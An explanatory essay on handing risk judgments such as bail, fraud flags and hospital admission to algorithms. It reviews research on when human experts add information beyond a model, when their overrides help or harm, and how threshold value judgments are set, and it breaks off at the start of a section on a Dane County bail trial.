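# Handing risk judgments to machines: when human experts become redundant, when investigations are repeated, and who answers for the result

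## What does it mean to hand a risk judgment to a machine?

A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely a person, place or case is to cause, suffer or involve harm. Judges estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, doctors whether a patient can safely go home, and benefit officers whether a claim is honest. A machine may now produce an estimate before any of them does. The best-studied examples come from American criminal courts. They are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which computes a score from nine factors, and COMPAS, a commercial tool whose vendor publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on such tools in *Man and Machine* and found that most of them use older statistical methods. They found only one field use of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The word "machine" therefore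 covers any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into an estimate, from a points table that a clerk could add up by hand to a neural network.

### Prediction, decision and investigation

The machine's estimate is a prediction, which does not by itself decide the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out the steps for a court. Nobody can yet observe the outcome, Y, such as a new arrest or a missed hearing. The machine computes its prediction, f(X), from recorded characteristics X (age, charges and criminal history). The judge forms a separate prediction, g(X, U, ε), where U is private information about the case that the judge has and the machine lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness that day. The decision, D, comes last and can be bail, release or prison.

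A court needs more than a prediction to make a decision. A judge may care about deterrence or retribution as well as risk. Somebody must also choose a threshold, because the machine's raw output is a probability and the court has to either act or not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the question of whether a 35 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk as normative, not empirical. A lower threshold puts more harmless people in the high-risk group, a higher one leaves more dangerous people out of it, and data cannot determine which mix of errors a court should accept.

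Investigation differs from prediction and decision because it adds facts that were not in any record when the machine ran. Someone interviews the claimant, rings the employer or visits the address, and what they learn may change both the prediction and the decision.

These steps can easily merge into one, with or without a computer. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how the Pennsylvania parole board worked in the late 1970s. An interviewer rated each prisoner's risk of future crime and made a recommendation, and the board, which was ultimately responsible, made the decision. In 743 final decisions, the board departed from the interviewer's recommendation once. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, but none of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula with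 three variables (type of offence, number of convictions, breaches of prison rules) reached a correlation of 0.22, which is still modest. Although two parties formally judged every case, there was probably only one judgment, and a weak one, unless the board independently reached the interviewer's view 742 times.

### Where the machine sits

Offices use the machine at different points in this sequence. Predictions from the PSA and COMPAS serve as advice. An official reads them alongside the rest of the file and may count them among the reasons for the final decision. A tax inspectorate that picks returns for audit by their score uses the prediction as a lead, which is only a reason to investigate. The inspector may not count the score as a reason for the final decision, and so has no grounds for acting if the audit finds nothing.

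Under selective automation, the machine decides some cases and people decide the rest. An early example comes from the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where Dawes taught. He found that a formula based on grades and test scores could have eliminated 55 per cent of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without eliminating anyone it accepted. The department decided to screen by formula, but before it relied on the formula, Dawes secretly tested it. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then included some low scorers who seemed to have a strength that grades and scores did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every low scorer with a particular strength, there was a higher scorer with a comparable one. But the test compared the formula only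 with the committee's own choices, so it could not show whether some rejected applicants would have made good psychologists.

Full automation removes the person from every case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that courts using risk tools still leave the final decision to a human adjudicator. The philosophers Bishop and Trout defend full automation, contending that experts would sometimes do better to hand their whole caseload to a formula a bright eight-year-old could work out, and then abide by the child's answer.

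Bishop and Trout recommend relinquishment, which means giving a judgment to a machine and giving up the power to overrule it. Delegation is milder because a person keeps that power. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr (2016) discuss the choice people face with "expert robots", systems like Watson, which IBM adapted for medicine after it beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In their view, people can either stay in total control and accept the fallibility of human experts, or relinquish some control for the sake of better results.

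People may also relinquish control without choosing to. Millar and Kerr quote a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which a society drifts into such dependence on machines that it has no practical choice but to accept their decisions, and they argue that the basic logic is not far-fetched. Suppose the law lets an official overrule a risk score, but she has four minutes for each file, cannot look at the inputs, and must explain every departure to a manager. Legally she has only delegated the judgment, but in practice she has relinquished control over it. A high rate of agreement with the score does not prove that this has happened, since a careful official would also nearly always agree with a very good model. Cases in which the score is plainly wrong and the official had the means to find out are better evidence.

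### A benefit office with 10,000 files

A hypothetical benefit office holds 10,000 files, 100 of them fraudulent. A model scores every file and flags 500, of which 80 are fraudulent. It therefore wrongly flags 420 files and misses 20 fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

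The model catches 80 of the 100 frauds, so its sensitivity, the share of frauds it catches, is 80 per cent. It also flags 420 honest people, for a total of 500 flags. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, is therefore 16 per cent.

Newcomers often find it hard to believe that both percentages describe the same model. The model is not careless with honest claimants: it flags 420 of 9,900, about 4.2 per cent. But honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small slice of the honest group is still a larger crowd than most of the fraudulent group. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the general formula. Write P for the base rate (the share of all files that are fraudulent), α for the sensitivity, and β for the specificity (the share of honest files that the model correctly leaves alone). Then

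precision = Pα / (Pα + (1 − P)(1 − β)).

For the benefit office this is (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.0424), or 0.008 / 0.050, which is 0.16 again.

The formula also shows how much precision depends on the share of fraudulent files an office handles. If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed but 1,000 of the 10,000 files are fraudulent, the model catches 800 frauds and flags about 382 honest people, so precision rises to 68 per cent. If half the files are fraudulent, it reaches 95 per cent. An office that bought the model after a trial on an evenly mixed sample would therefore find it much less precise on its real files. To reach even 50 per cent precision at the true base rate while still catching 80 frauds, the model could flag no more than 80 honest people, or 0.8 per cent of all the honest people in the files.

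Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model classifies 9,560 of the 10,000 files correctly, or 95.6 per cent, but a model that flagged nobody would score 99 per cent and catch no fraud. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly note that where fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Whether 16 per cent is too low depends on how the flag is used. A flagged file is sixteen times as likely to be fraudulent as a file drawn at random, so the flag is a valuable lead if checking each file doesn't cost too much. But stopping someone's payments because of the flag alone would be wrong about five times in six.

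The invented model is, if anything, more accurate than real ones. Researchers often measure how well a tool separates true cases from false ones across all thresholds by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. The benefit office's flag, taken alone, has an AUC of about 0.88. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six American pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The comparison is loose, because predicting what a defendant will do is a different task from detecting existing fraud. But a model as weak as those would flag many more honest people to catch the same 80 frauds.

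### The official with 500 flags

If the official who receives the flags stops payment every time, she ends up with 80 frauds stopped, 420 honest people wronged and 20 frauds missed, the same result as if the model had run alone. She is redundant because her involvement does not improve the machine's decisions. If she ignores the list and works as she always has, the score is redundant instead. If she reads through every file again, weighing the same records the model has already weighed, the office pays for the same assessment twice. This is duplicated investigation, and it is hard to defend if the model weighs those records better than she does.

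A further option is for the official to check only what the machine could not have taken into account. If the model works from declared income, payment history and changes of address, she can leave those alone and spend her hour phoning the landlord. Her usefulness then depends on whether she has, or can get, information relevant to fraud that the model doesn't have. An expert may have such information even when her own predictions are less accurate than the machine's. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical test for whether she does.

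### Formulas, clinicians and the broken leg

Psychologists were debating how to divide work between experts and formulas long before offices had computers. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining the facts of a case. In clinical prediction a person combines them mentally, while in statistical prediction, which later writers also call mechanical, a formula combines them. The distinction concerns only how the facts are combined, so a formula can use a nurse's impression as an input. In all of the roughly twenty comparative studies Meehl had, the formula did as well as the clinician or better. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology.

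Many more comparisons followed. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis from 2000, and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical prediction on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies. In a later preface, partly reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and said that no more than 5 per cent favoured the clinician. The formula was therefore seldom less accurate than the clinician, but in more than half of the studies it was not substantially better. Where the two are about equally accurate, the case for the formula is that it is cheaper and more consistent.

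One study that Dawes and colleagues summarise suggests that experts can notice what matters but combine it badly into an overall judgment. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, rated each slide on nine dimensions, and judged the overall severity. Their overall judgments had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined ratings from the same pathologists did predict survival modestly.

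The exceptions, mostly medical, are consistent with this. In one study, a critical care specialist predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive-care patients, but the specialist had also examined the patients and taken their histories. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a result is ambiguous, because the formula might have predicted better if given the same facts. A later version, APACHE-III, did beat clinical judgment at predicting survival to discharge. Private information can therefore give experts a real advantage, but they may lose it if the office learns to record that information.

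Some facts can't be handled that way, and Meehl's example of one has become standard. A formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stay with the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the data, yet a single broken leg overrides everything the formula contains. In the benefit office, the equivalent might be a letter showing that the wages on a flagged claimant's record belong to another woman with the same name. The official who finds it should clear the file whatever the score.

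The broken-leg example justifies fewer exceptions than it seems to, because a person who is allowed to set the formula aside for a broken leg may also set it aside for a hunch. The applicants whom Dawes got past the Oregon screen each had some special strength, and a sympathetic reader might have seen each as an exception. Dawes and colleagues also describe research that split expert judgments into three parts: the part that a simple weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce, random inconsistency, and a steady remainder that presumably reflected intuition. Only the first part correlated with what later happened. However, the experts in that research worked from inputs that could be coded, and a letter about a namesake's wages is a new fact that was never among those inputs.

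## When can a human add anything to a prediction?

Much of what officials bring to a case is less reliable than the letter about the namesake's wages. An official may distrust a claimant's manner on the phone, and that distrust may improve the prediction a lot or not at all. The office can find out by checking whether, among files that the model scores alike, her judgments still tend to match the facts.

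### The information condition

Suppose 100 flagged files are identical in every recorded field, and 16 of them are fraudulent. The model has to give them all the same score. The official reads them, makes her calls and picks out 25 as suspicious. If 4 of the 25 are fraudulent, the rate among her picks is 16 per cent, the same as in the whole group, and the office learns nothing new from her opinion. If 10 are fraudulent, the rate is 40 per cent among her picks and 8 per cent among the other 75, so she must have found something that is not in the recorded fields.

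Alur and colleagues express the first outcome as a condition. Let Y be the outcome, X the machine's inputs and Ŷ the human's judgment. The human adds no information if

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which reads "Y is independent of Ŷ given X". Once the office knows X, learning what the human thinks does not change the probability of fraud. The condition can fail only if some private information, U, affects both the outcome and the judgment. A claimant's accent may sway the official without having anything to do with fraud. A second job may have everything to do with fraud without her noticing it. In neither case does she add information.

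The condition does not depend on any particular algorithm, so if it fails, the official knows something that no model working from X can supply. An office can also test whether she adds anything to its existing model's score by using that score in place of X. A positive result then means less, because she may only be making good use of recorded facts that the model handles badly, in which case a better model could make her redundant.

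### An inaccurate expert who knows something

It is tempting to skip all this and compare the expert's accuracy with the machine's. Alur and colleagues give an example of why that fails. Suppose that

Y = X + U + ε₁,

where X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, U anywhere between −1 and 1, and ε₁ is random noise with a variance of 1. The algorithm has only X, so the best it can do is to predict X. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from the missing U.

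The expert observes both X and U but uses them crudely. She reduces each to its sign, +1 or −1, and adds some noise of her own:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂.

Her mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's, and the best linear rescaling of her predictions lowers it only to 1.92. An office that compared only their errors would dismiss her, although her predictions contain sign(U) and the algorithm's do not. The office could instead subtract sign(X) from her prediction and add a quarter of what remains to the algorithm's prediction, which would reduce the algorithm's error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

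Suppose a different expert ignores U and predicts sign(X) + ε₂. Her mean squared error is also 2.67, but unlike the first expert, she could not help the office. The office therefore cannot tell from their accuracy which expert to keep.

### Swapping the expert's judgments

Nobody has recorded U, so the office cannot look for it directly. Alur and colleagues propose a test, ExpertTest, that uses pairs of similar cases instead. The analyst pairs cases that are as close as possible in X, ideally identical, and computes the expert's loss on them, for instance the share she got wrong. For each pair, a computer then swaps the expert's two judgments with a probability of one half, so that each case receives the judgment she made about the other. It computes the loss on this artificial dataset and repeats the exercise many times, perhaps 1,000. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the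 artificial loss is lower than the real one, with ties broken at random. It is roughly the probability that the expert would have done this well by luck.

If the expert has no information beyond X, any difference between her judgments of two cases with the same X is due to chance. Swapping those judgments should then lower the loss about as often as it raises it. If nearly every dataset made by such swaps has a higher loss than the real one, she was using information outside X to tell the cases apart.

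The test is simple when outcomes and judgments are both yes or no. Suppose two claimants have the same record, one of them is a fraud, and the official stops one payment and lets the other through. She has stopped either the fraud's payment or the honest claimant's. Pairs in which both claimants are honest, or in which she treated both alike, do not matter, because swapping her two decisions leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. The analyst therefore compares the number of remaining pairs she got right with the number she got wrong. A swap in any of these pairs adds or removes one missed fraud and one wrongly stopped payment together, so the result does not depend on how much worse one error is than the other.

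If the paired cases differ in X, an expert may tell them apart by a recorded fact, and the test will wrongly indicate that the expert has private information. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with an expert who knew nothing beyond X. When they forced all 500 into pairs, the test gave this false result every time.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency department

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors have to admit these patients or send them home. A standard points table, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates patients from 0 to 23 on nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated an admission as correct if the patient had an adverse outcome,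 which meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning to hospital within 30 days. About 42 per cent of the patients had an adverse outcome.

| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
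| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A cut-off of 1 or 2 gives more correct decisions than the doctors made and misses only slightly more of the patients in danger. But the doctors had information that the score lacked. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. In 44 pairs, the patients had different outcomes and the doctors had made different decisions about them. The decisions matched the outcomes in 42 of these pairs and were reversed in 2, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The score groups laboratory values into coarse bands, so the doctors' advantage might have come only from seeing the exact values. When the researchers matched patients on the exact values instead, the count was still 36 to 6, although no two patients then matched perfectly.

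The study does not show what the doctors knew. They may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. This medication is not among the nine inputs and may be missing from the patient's record, but a doctor can ask about it. If that explains the doctors' advantage, adding the medication as a tenth input might capture part of it.

The result is also weak evidence of how much the doctors knew. There was nothing to count in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, and the doctors seldom treated two similar patients differently because they admitted 86 per cent of patients. Some of the recorded outcomes may be wrong, since a patient who went home, bled again and went to a hospital outside the system would count as a correct discharge. The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, but a patient already in a hospital bed may be more likely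 to get an urgent procedure. The researchers argue that this problem is small here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure.

The assumption is much less plausible for people whose job is to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with algorithmic alerts about struggling students. In one example, drawn from a real case, an adviser builds a timetable around nearby classrooms for a student whose medical condition makes long walks impossible, and the student earns good grades. The researchers call such advice expertly targeted if it helps, responds to information the algorithm lacks, and helps more because of that information. Among students with identical records, a link between advice and later grades could mean that the advice is expertly targeted.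 But it could also mean that the advice works for everyone, or that advisers recognise which students are in trouble and do nothing useful for them. Schechtman and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from data on records, actions and outcomes.

The researchers therefore treat a positive test as a necessary sign of expertise, but not as proof. Five of the 20 kinds of intervention that advisers could log passed the test, and from this the researchers estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted in this way. The advisers' written notes make the estimate more credible because they often mention money troubles and personal circumstances that the algorithm had no access to.

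### Finding the cases a model cannot separate

ExpertTest gives one answer for a whole caseload and needs close matches, which are hard to find when the input is something like an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace matched pairs with groups of cases that look alike to a chosen class of models. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

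|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so inside such a group no model's output has more than a slight connection with the outcome.

The method divides the cases into groups of this kind and, within each group, fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. If the judgment has no linear relation to the outcome, the slope is zero and the judgment does not affect the prediction. If it has one, the new prediction's squared error is lower than that of every model in the class by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)², give or take 2α. For example, suppose half the files in a group are fraudulent, and the official correctly classifies 70 per cent of the fraudulent files and 70 per cent of the others. The covariance is then 0.10, and using her judgment reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

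Alur and colleagues tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But in the 148 images (29.6 per cent) where all eight models predicted a collapse, each radiologist's judgments correlated more closely with the truth than any model's predictions. The first radiologist correctly classified 42.9 per cent of the healthy lungs in this group, all of which the models had misclassified.

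The radiologists' advantage is smaller than it first appears. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so she was right 107 times, compared with 106 for the models and 97 for the second radiologist. Whether the radiologists improved on the models therefore depends on how a hospital weighs a missed collapse against a false alarm. A majority vote of five other radiologists decided which patients counted as having a collapsed lung, and those five may share habits of reading images with the three who were tested.

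The radiologists saw the same images as the models but read them differently, in a way that a better model might learn. The paper's other experiment is closer to the case of the official with her telephone, because people had information that the algorithms lacked. They looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded, while the algorithms had only 33 features coded from each photograph. The best group of people was right 67.3 per cent of the time, and a model built from simple decision trees was right 72.2 per cent of the time. Yet among photographs that this model scored alike, the people's guesses helped to predict the outcome.

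### Information that changes no decision

A person can have real information and still not improve any decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses an institution that sees a machine's score and can either act on it or hand the decision to an official who knows more. Xu calls this handover delegation, though here the decision goes to a person rather than to a machine. The official's goals may differ from the institution's. Xu imagines a child-protection worker who has useful knowledge of families but investigates too few of them because investigating takes effort.

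Each party acts once the probability passes a threshold, which depends on how bad it considers the two possible errors. For the benefit office,

threshold = cost of wrongly stopping a payment / (cost of wrongly stopping a payment + cost of missing a fraud).

Suppose the institution puts these costs at 2 and 3. Its threshold is 2/5, or 0.40. The official considers the two errors equally bad, so her threshold is 0.50. All numbers here and in the table are illustrative. The last two columns give the cost of the errors per 100 files, using the institution's costs.

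| Machine's score | What the official knows moves it to | Institution acts on the score | Official decides | The official is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 or 0.60 | 90 | 65 | useful |
| 0.30 | 0.25 or 0.38 | 90 | 90 | redundant |
| 0.45 | 0.42 or 0.60 | 110 | 118 | harmful |

In the first row, the institution without the official stops no payments and misses 30 frauds, at a cost of 90. The official knows enough to split the 100 files into 75 with a 0.20 probability of fraud and 25 with a 0.60 probability. She stops payment on the 25, which catches 15 frauds and wrongs 10 honest people. The total cost is 65, with 20 for the honest people and 45 for the 15 frauds she misses.

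In the second row she also knows something, since a file at 0.38 is about 50% more likely to be fraudulent than one at 0.25. But neither figure reaches anyone's threshold, so she pays every claim, as the institution would have done.

In the third row the institution would stop all the payments, because 0.45 is above 0.40. The official stops only the files at 0.60 and pays those at 0.42. This is right by her own standards, but by the institution's she lets through too many frauds. Her knowledge doesn't make up for this, because the institution would still have stopped every payment if it had known everything she knew. Given enough files, her decisions would pass ExpertTest, since the payments she stops are more often fraudulent. An office could therefore show that its officials have expertise and still get worse results by its own standards when it lets them decide.

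Xu proves that, in general, handing over the decision helps if and only if the official's knowledge can move the probability below both thresholds in one case and above both in the other. The two possible figures must therefore be further apart than the thresholds, but that isn't sufficient. In the second and third rows, the figures are 0.13 and 0.18 apart respectively and the thresholds only 0.10 apart, yet the official doesn't help.

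A better-informed official can do more damage than a less-informed one. At a score of 0.55, both parties would stop the payment. If the official's knowledge moves the score to 0.52 or 0.60, she still stops every payment and does no harm. If she knows more, so that the score moves to 0.45 or 0.65, she pays the files at 0.45, and the cost per 100 files rises from 90 to 102.5. She becomes useful only when she knows a great deal more, enough to move the score to 0.30 or 0.80, and the cost falls to 65. An institution can avoid the harm in the middle case by keeping those decisions for itself, but only if it is free to choose when to hand over. Xu shows that, unless the two parties' thresholds coincide or the official's evidence can settle a case outright, a compulsory human decision will be worse than none at some scores.

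The model assumes that the institution knows the official's threshold and the quality of her information, and that she updates probabilities perfectly. Real institutions rarely know this much. The model also leaves out the obvious remedy of asking the official for her facts instead of her decision. Suppose her knowledge moves a score of 0.30 to 0.20 or 0.45. She would pay every claim, so she is redundant as a decision-maker. But if she reported what she had found, the institution would stop the payments at 0.45 and reduce its costs from 90 to 80. This works only if she reports honestly even though she knows the institution will stop payments she would have made.

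### Who decides how bad each error is?

The official in the third row is harmful only if the institution has weighed the consequences of errors correctly. If it has underestimated the harm to honest people whose payments stop, her higher threshold corrects that mistake. She is then contributing a value judgment about errors, which doesn't depend on her skill at predicting fraud.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, separate prediction from judgment, which they define as working out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise. A machine can supply the prediction, but somebody still has to supply the judgment, which they assume takes effort. They find that prediction and judgment make each other more valuable as long as the judgment is not too difficult.

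The emergency departments faced a choice of this kind. On the rounded figures, replacing the doctors' decisions with a cut-off of 2 would have avoided about 400 unnecessary admissions but sent home roughly 30 more patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. Whether avoiding about thirteen admissions justifies one such discharge is a value judgment, like the choice of a court's threshold. But the hospital can make that judgment once for all patients when it sets the cut-off, so doctors don't need to make it again for each patient.

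Differences in how much an error harms people do not necessarily require case-by-case decisions either. If wrongly stopping a payment does three times as much harm to a claimant with no other income, the harm rises from 2 to 6 and the threshold from 0.40 to 0.67. As long as the file records other income, the office can set two thresholds and publish both. A claimant's payments then do not depend on which official handles the file, as they could if each official decided. An official who applies a private threshold of 0.50 to every file is also following a general rule, but one that nobody else has approved.

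The case for individual judgment is stronger when nobody can write the rule in advance. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgment" to mean only decisions whose objective people cannot put into code. They find that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less, so a better model may reduce the value of some of the judgment an office's officials provide. Thinking through every combination of circumstances beforehand may also take more work than waiting to see which ones occur.

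The other good reason for judging case by case is an unrecorded fact that changes how much harm an error would do. Unlike the broken leg, it leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose the official rings a flagged claimant and learns that he will lose his home on Friday if the payment stops. This is not evidence about whether he is a fraud, but it is a good reason to want stronger evidence before she acts. ExpertTest cannot detect this contribution, and if she departed from the score only for such reasons, it would find that she had added nothing. The test can ignore the relative harm of different errors only if those harms are the same in every case. It also checks whether her decisions are associated with fraud, which an eviction date does not predict.

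## Do people who overrule predictions decide better than the machine?

An official with information the machine lacks can improve on it only if she overrides it in the right cases. If she also overrides it in enough of the wrong cases, the machine would have done better alone. Researchers have measured this balance in laboratory experiments, where every question has a known answer. They have also studied it in courts, child-protection offices and a university, although the right decision in those settings is often unknown.

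### People and machines in the laboratory

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments mostly tested how well people decide when they can overrule the AI.

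The experiments used different units for performance, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of performances around the average), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one side did better by half a standard deviation.

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. Compared with the better one alone, the combination had a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where the better one averages 70 points and the standard deviation is 10, the combination would average 67.7. Compared with people alone, the g was 0.64, a gain of 6.4 points on the same test.

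The first comparison is demanding because the better party is identified after the event, whereas an office has to choose beforehand. When the two are nearly equal, luck partly determines which counts as better, and this makes the standard slightly harder to meet.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the two together did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

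| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that the errors of the two are unrelated and that people keep any answer on which both agree. For the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would be right about 48 per cent of the time, and the AI would be right in 69 per cent of those disagreements. To finish at 69 per cent accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in only about 60 per cent of the disagreements, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. For the birds, the same calculation shows that people picked the right answer in about 86 per cent of disagreements, compared with 61 per cent if they had always kept their own.

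Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Another reason may be arithmetic. A better machine is right more often when it and a person disagree, so the person has to choose more skilfully to avoid doing harm. The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. If newer systems are better than people at more tasks, and people still choose as they did with the hotel reviews, overriding will do more harm than we would expect from the pooled figure.

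### Learning when to trust the machine

People might choose better with practice, but few of the experiments gave them a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants answered about 30 questions in one session, with no practice round, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave such feedback.

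When people received feedback, the g against the better party was 0.12, and without feedback it was −0.17, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its output, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Of these two, only the loss is clearly different from zero. Explanations may help people see when the machine is reliable if they later learn whether it was right. Without that feedback, explanations may only make wrong answers more convincing.

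This evidence is correlational because none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, and the favourable figure for feedback with explanations rests on 24 results. But studies of lay people predicting reoffending also suggest that feedback helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in one well-known experiment did relatively well after immediate feedback on each prediction, while those in similar experiments without feedback did considerably worse.

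Working judges don't receive feedback like this. They may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved, and if they jail someone who would have caused no trouble, no evidence of the mistake ever appears.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The missing evidence is as much a problem for researchers as for judges. Suppose a judge has 100 defendants with the same risk score, releases 60 and jails 40. The police later rearrest 12 of the 60, or 20 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the 40 they would have rearrested if the judge had released them too. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It also arises when a hotline worker closes a call about a child without sending an investigator, or a benefit office pays a claim without checking it.

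The judge may have noticed something about the jailed defendants that made them riskier than the released ones. At the released defendants' rate of 20 per cent, 8 of the jailed defendants would have been a problem, but the true number could be 20. Using that rate assumes that the judge has no private information, and whether the judge has any is what the study is supposed to find out. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption in a simulation of sentencing in Virginia, which suggested that following the state's risk tool in every case would have meant less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the simulation as tentative.

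Courts that assign cases to judges at random offer a better way to fill the gap. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of those 70 are rearrested, while a lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of those 90 are rearrested. Because cases are assigned at random, the two judges' defendants are alike on average. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 20 people account for the extra 8 rearrests, a rate of 40 per cent. The rate among those the strict judge released was 14 per cent, so the strict judge was jailing riskier people. This method can't measure the risk of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jails.

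Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges in a 2018 study of bail, and tested a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They chose bail partly because the law required judges in their sample to consider only the risks of flight and rearrest. In sentencing, a judge may jail a low-risk offender as punishment, and a researcher who looked only at risk would wrongly count that as a bad prediction.

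According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm in this study could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges drew the additional people they jailed from all levels of risk, rather than mainly the highest. The reductions in crime and jailing are simulated, however, and no court has tried replacing judges' decisions with the algorithm's.

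### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when bail judges override an algorithm. They too used the random assignment of cases to deal with the missing outcomes. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

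The sample contained 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the successful group is about six people. Estimates for individual judges are also noisy, and one or two of the six may be there by luck. Still, the result is a poor argument for letting every judge override predictions. A court that withdrew the right from everyone would lose the good overrides of a few judges but avoid the mistakes of many others.

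### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the arrestee without a deposit. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the arrestee's scores on the PSA risk tool and the county's recommendation based on them. The same judge decided cases with and without this information.

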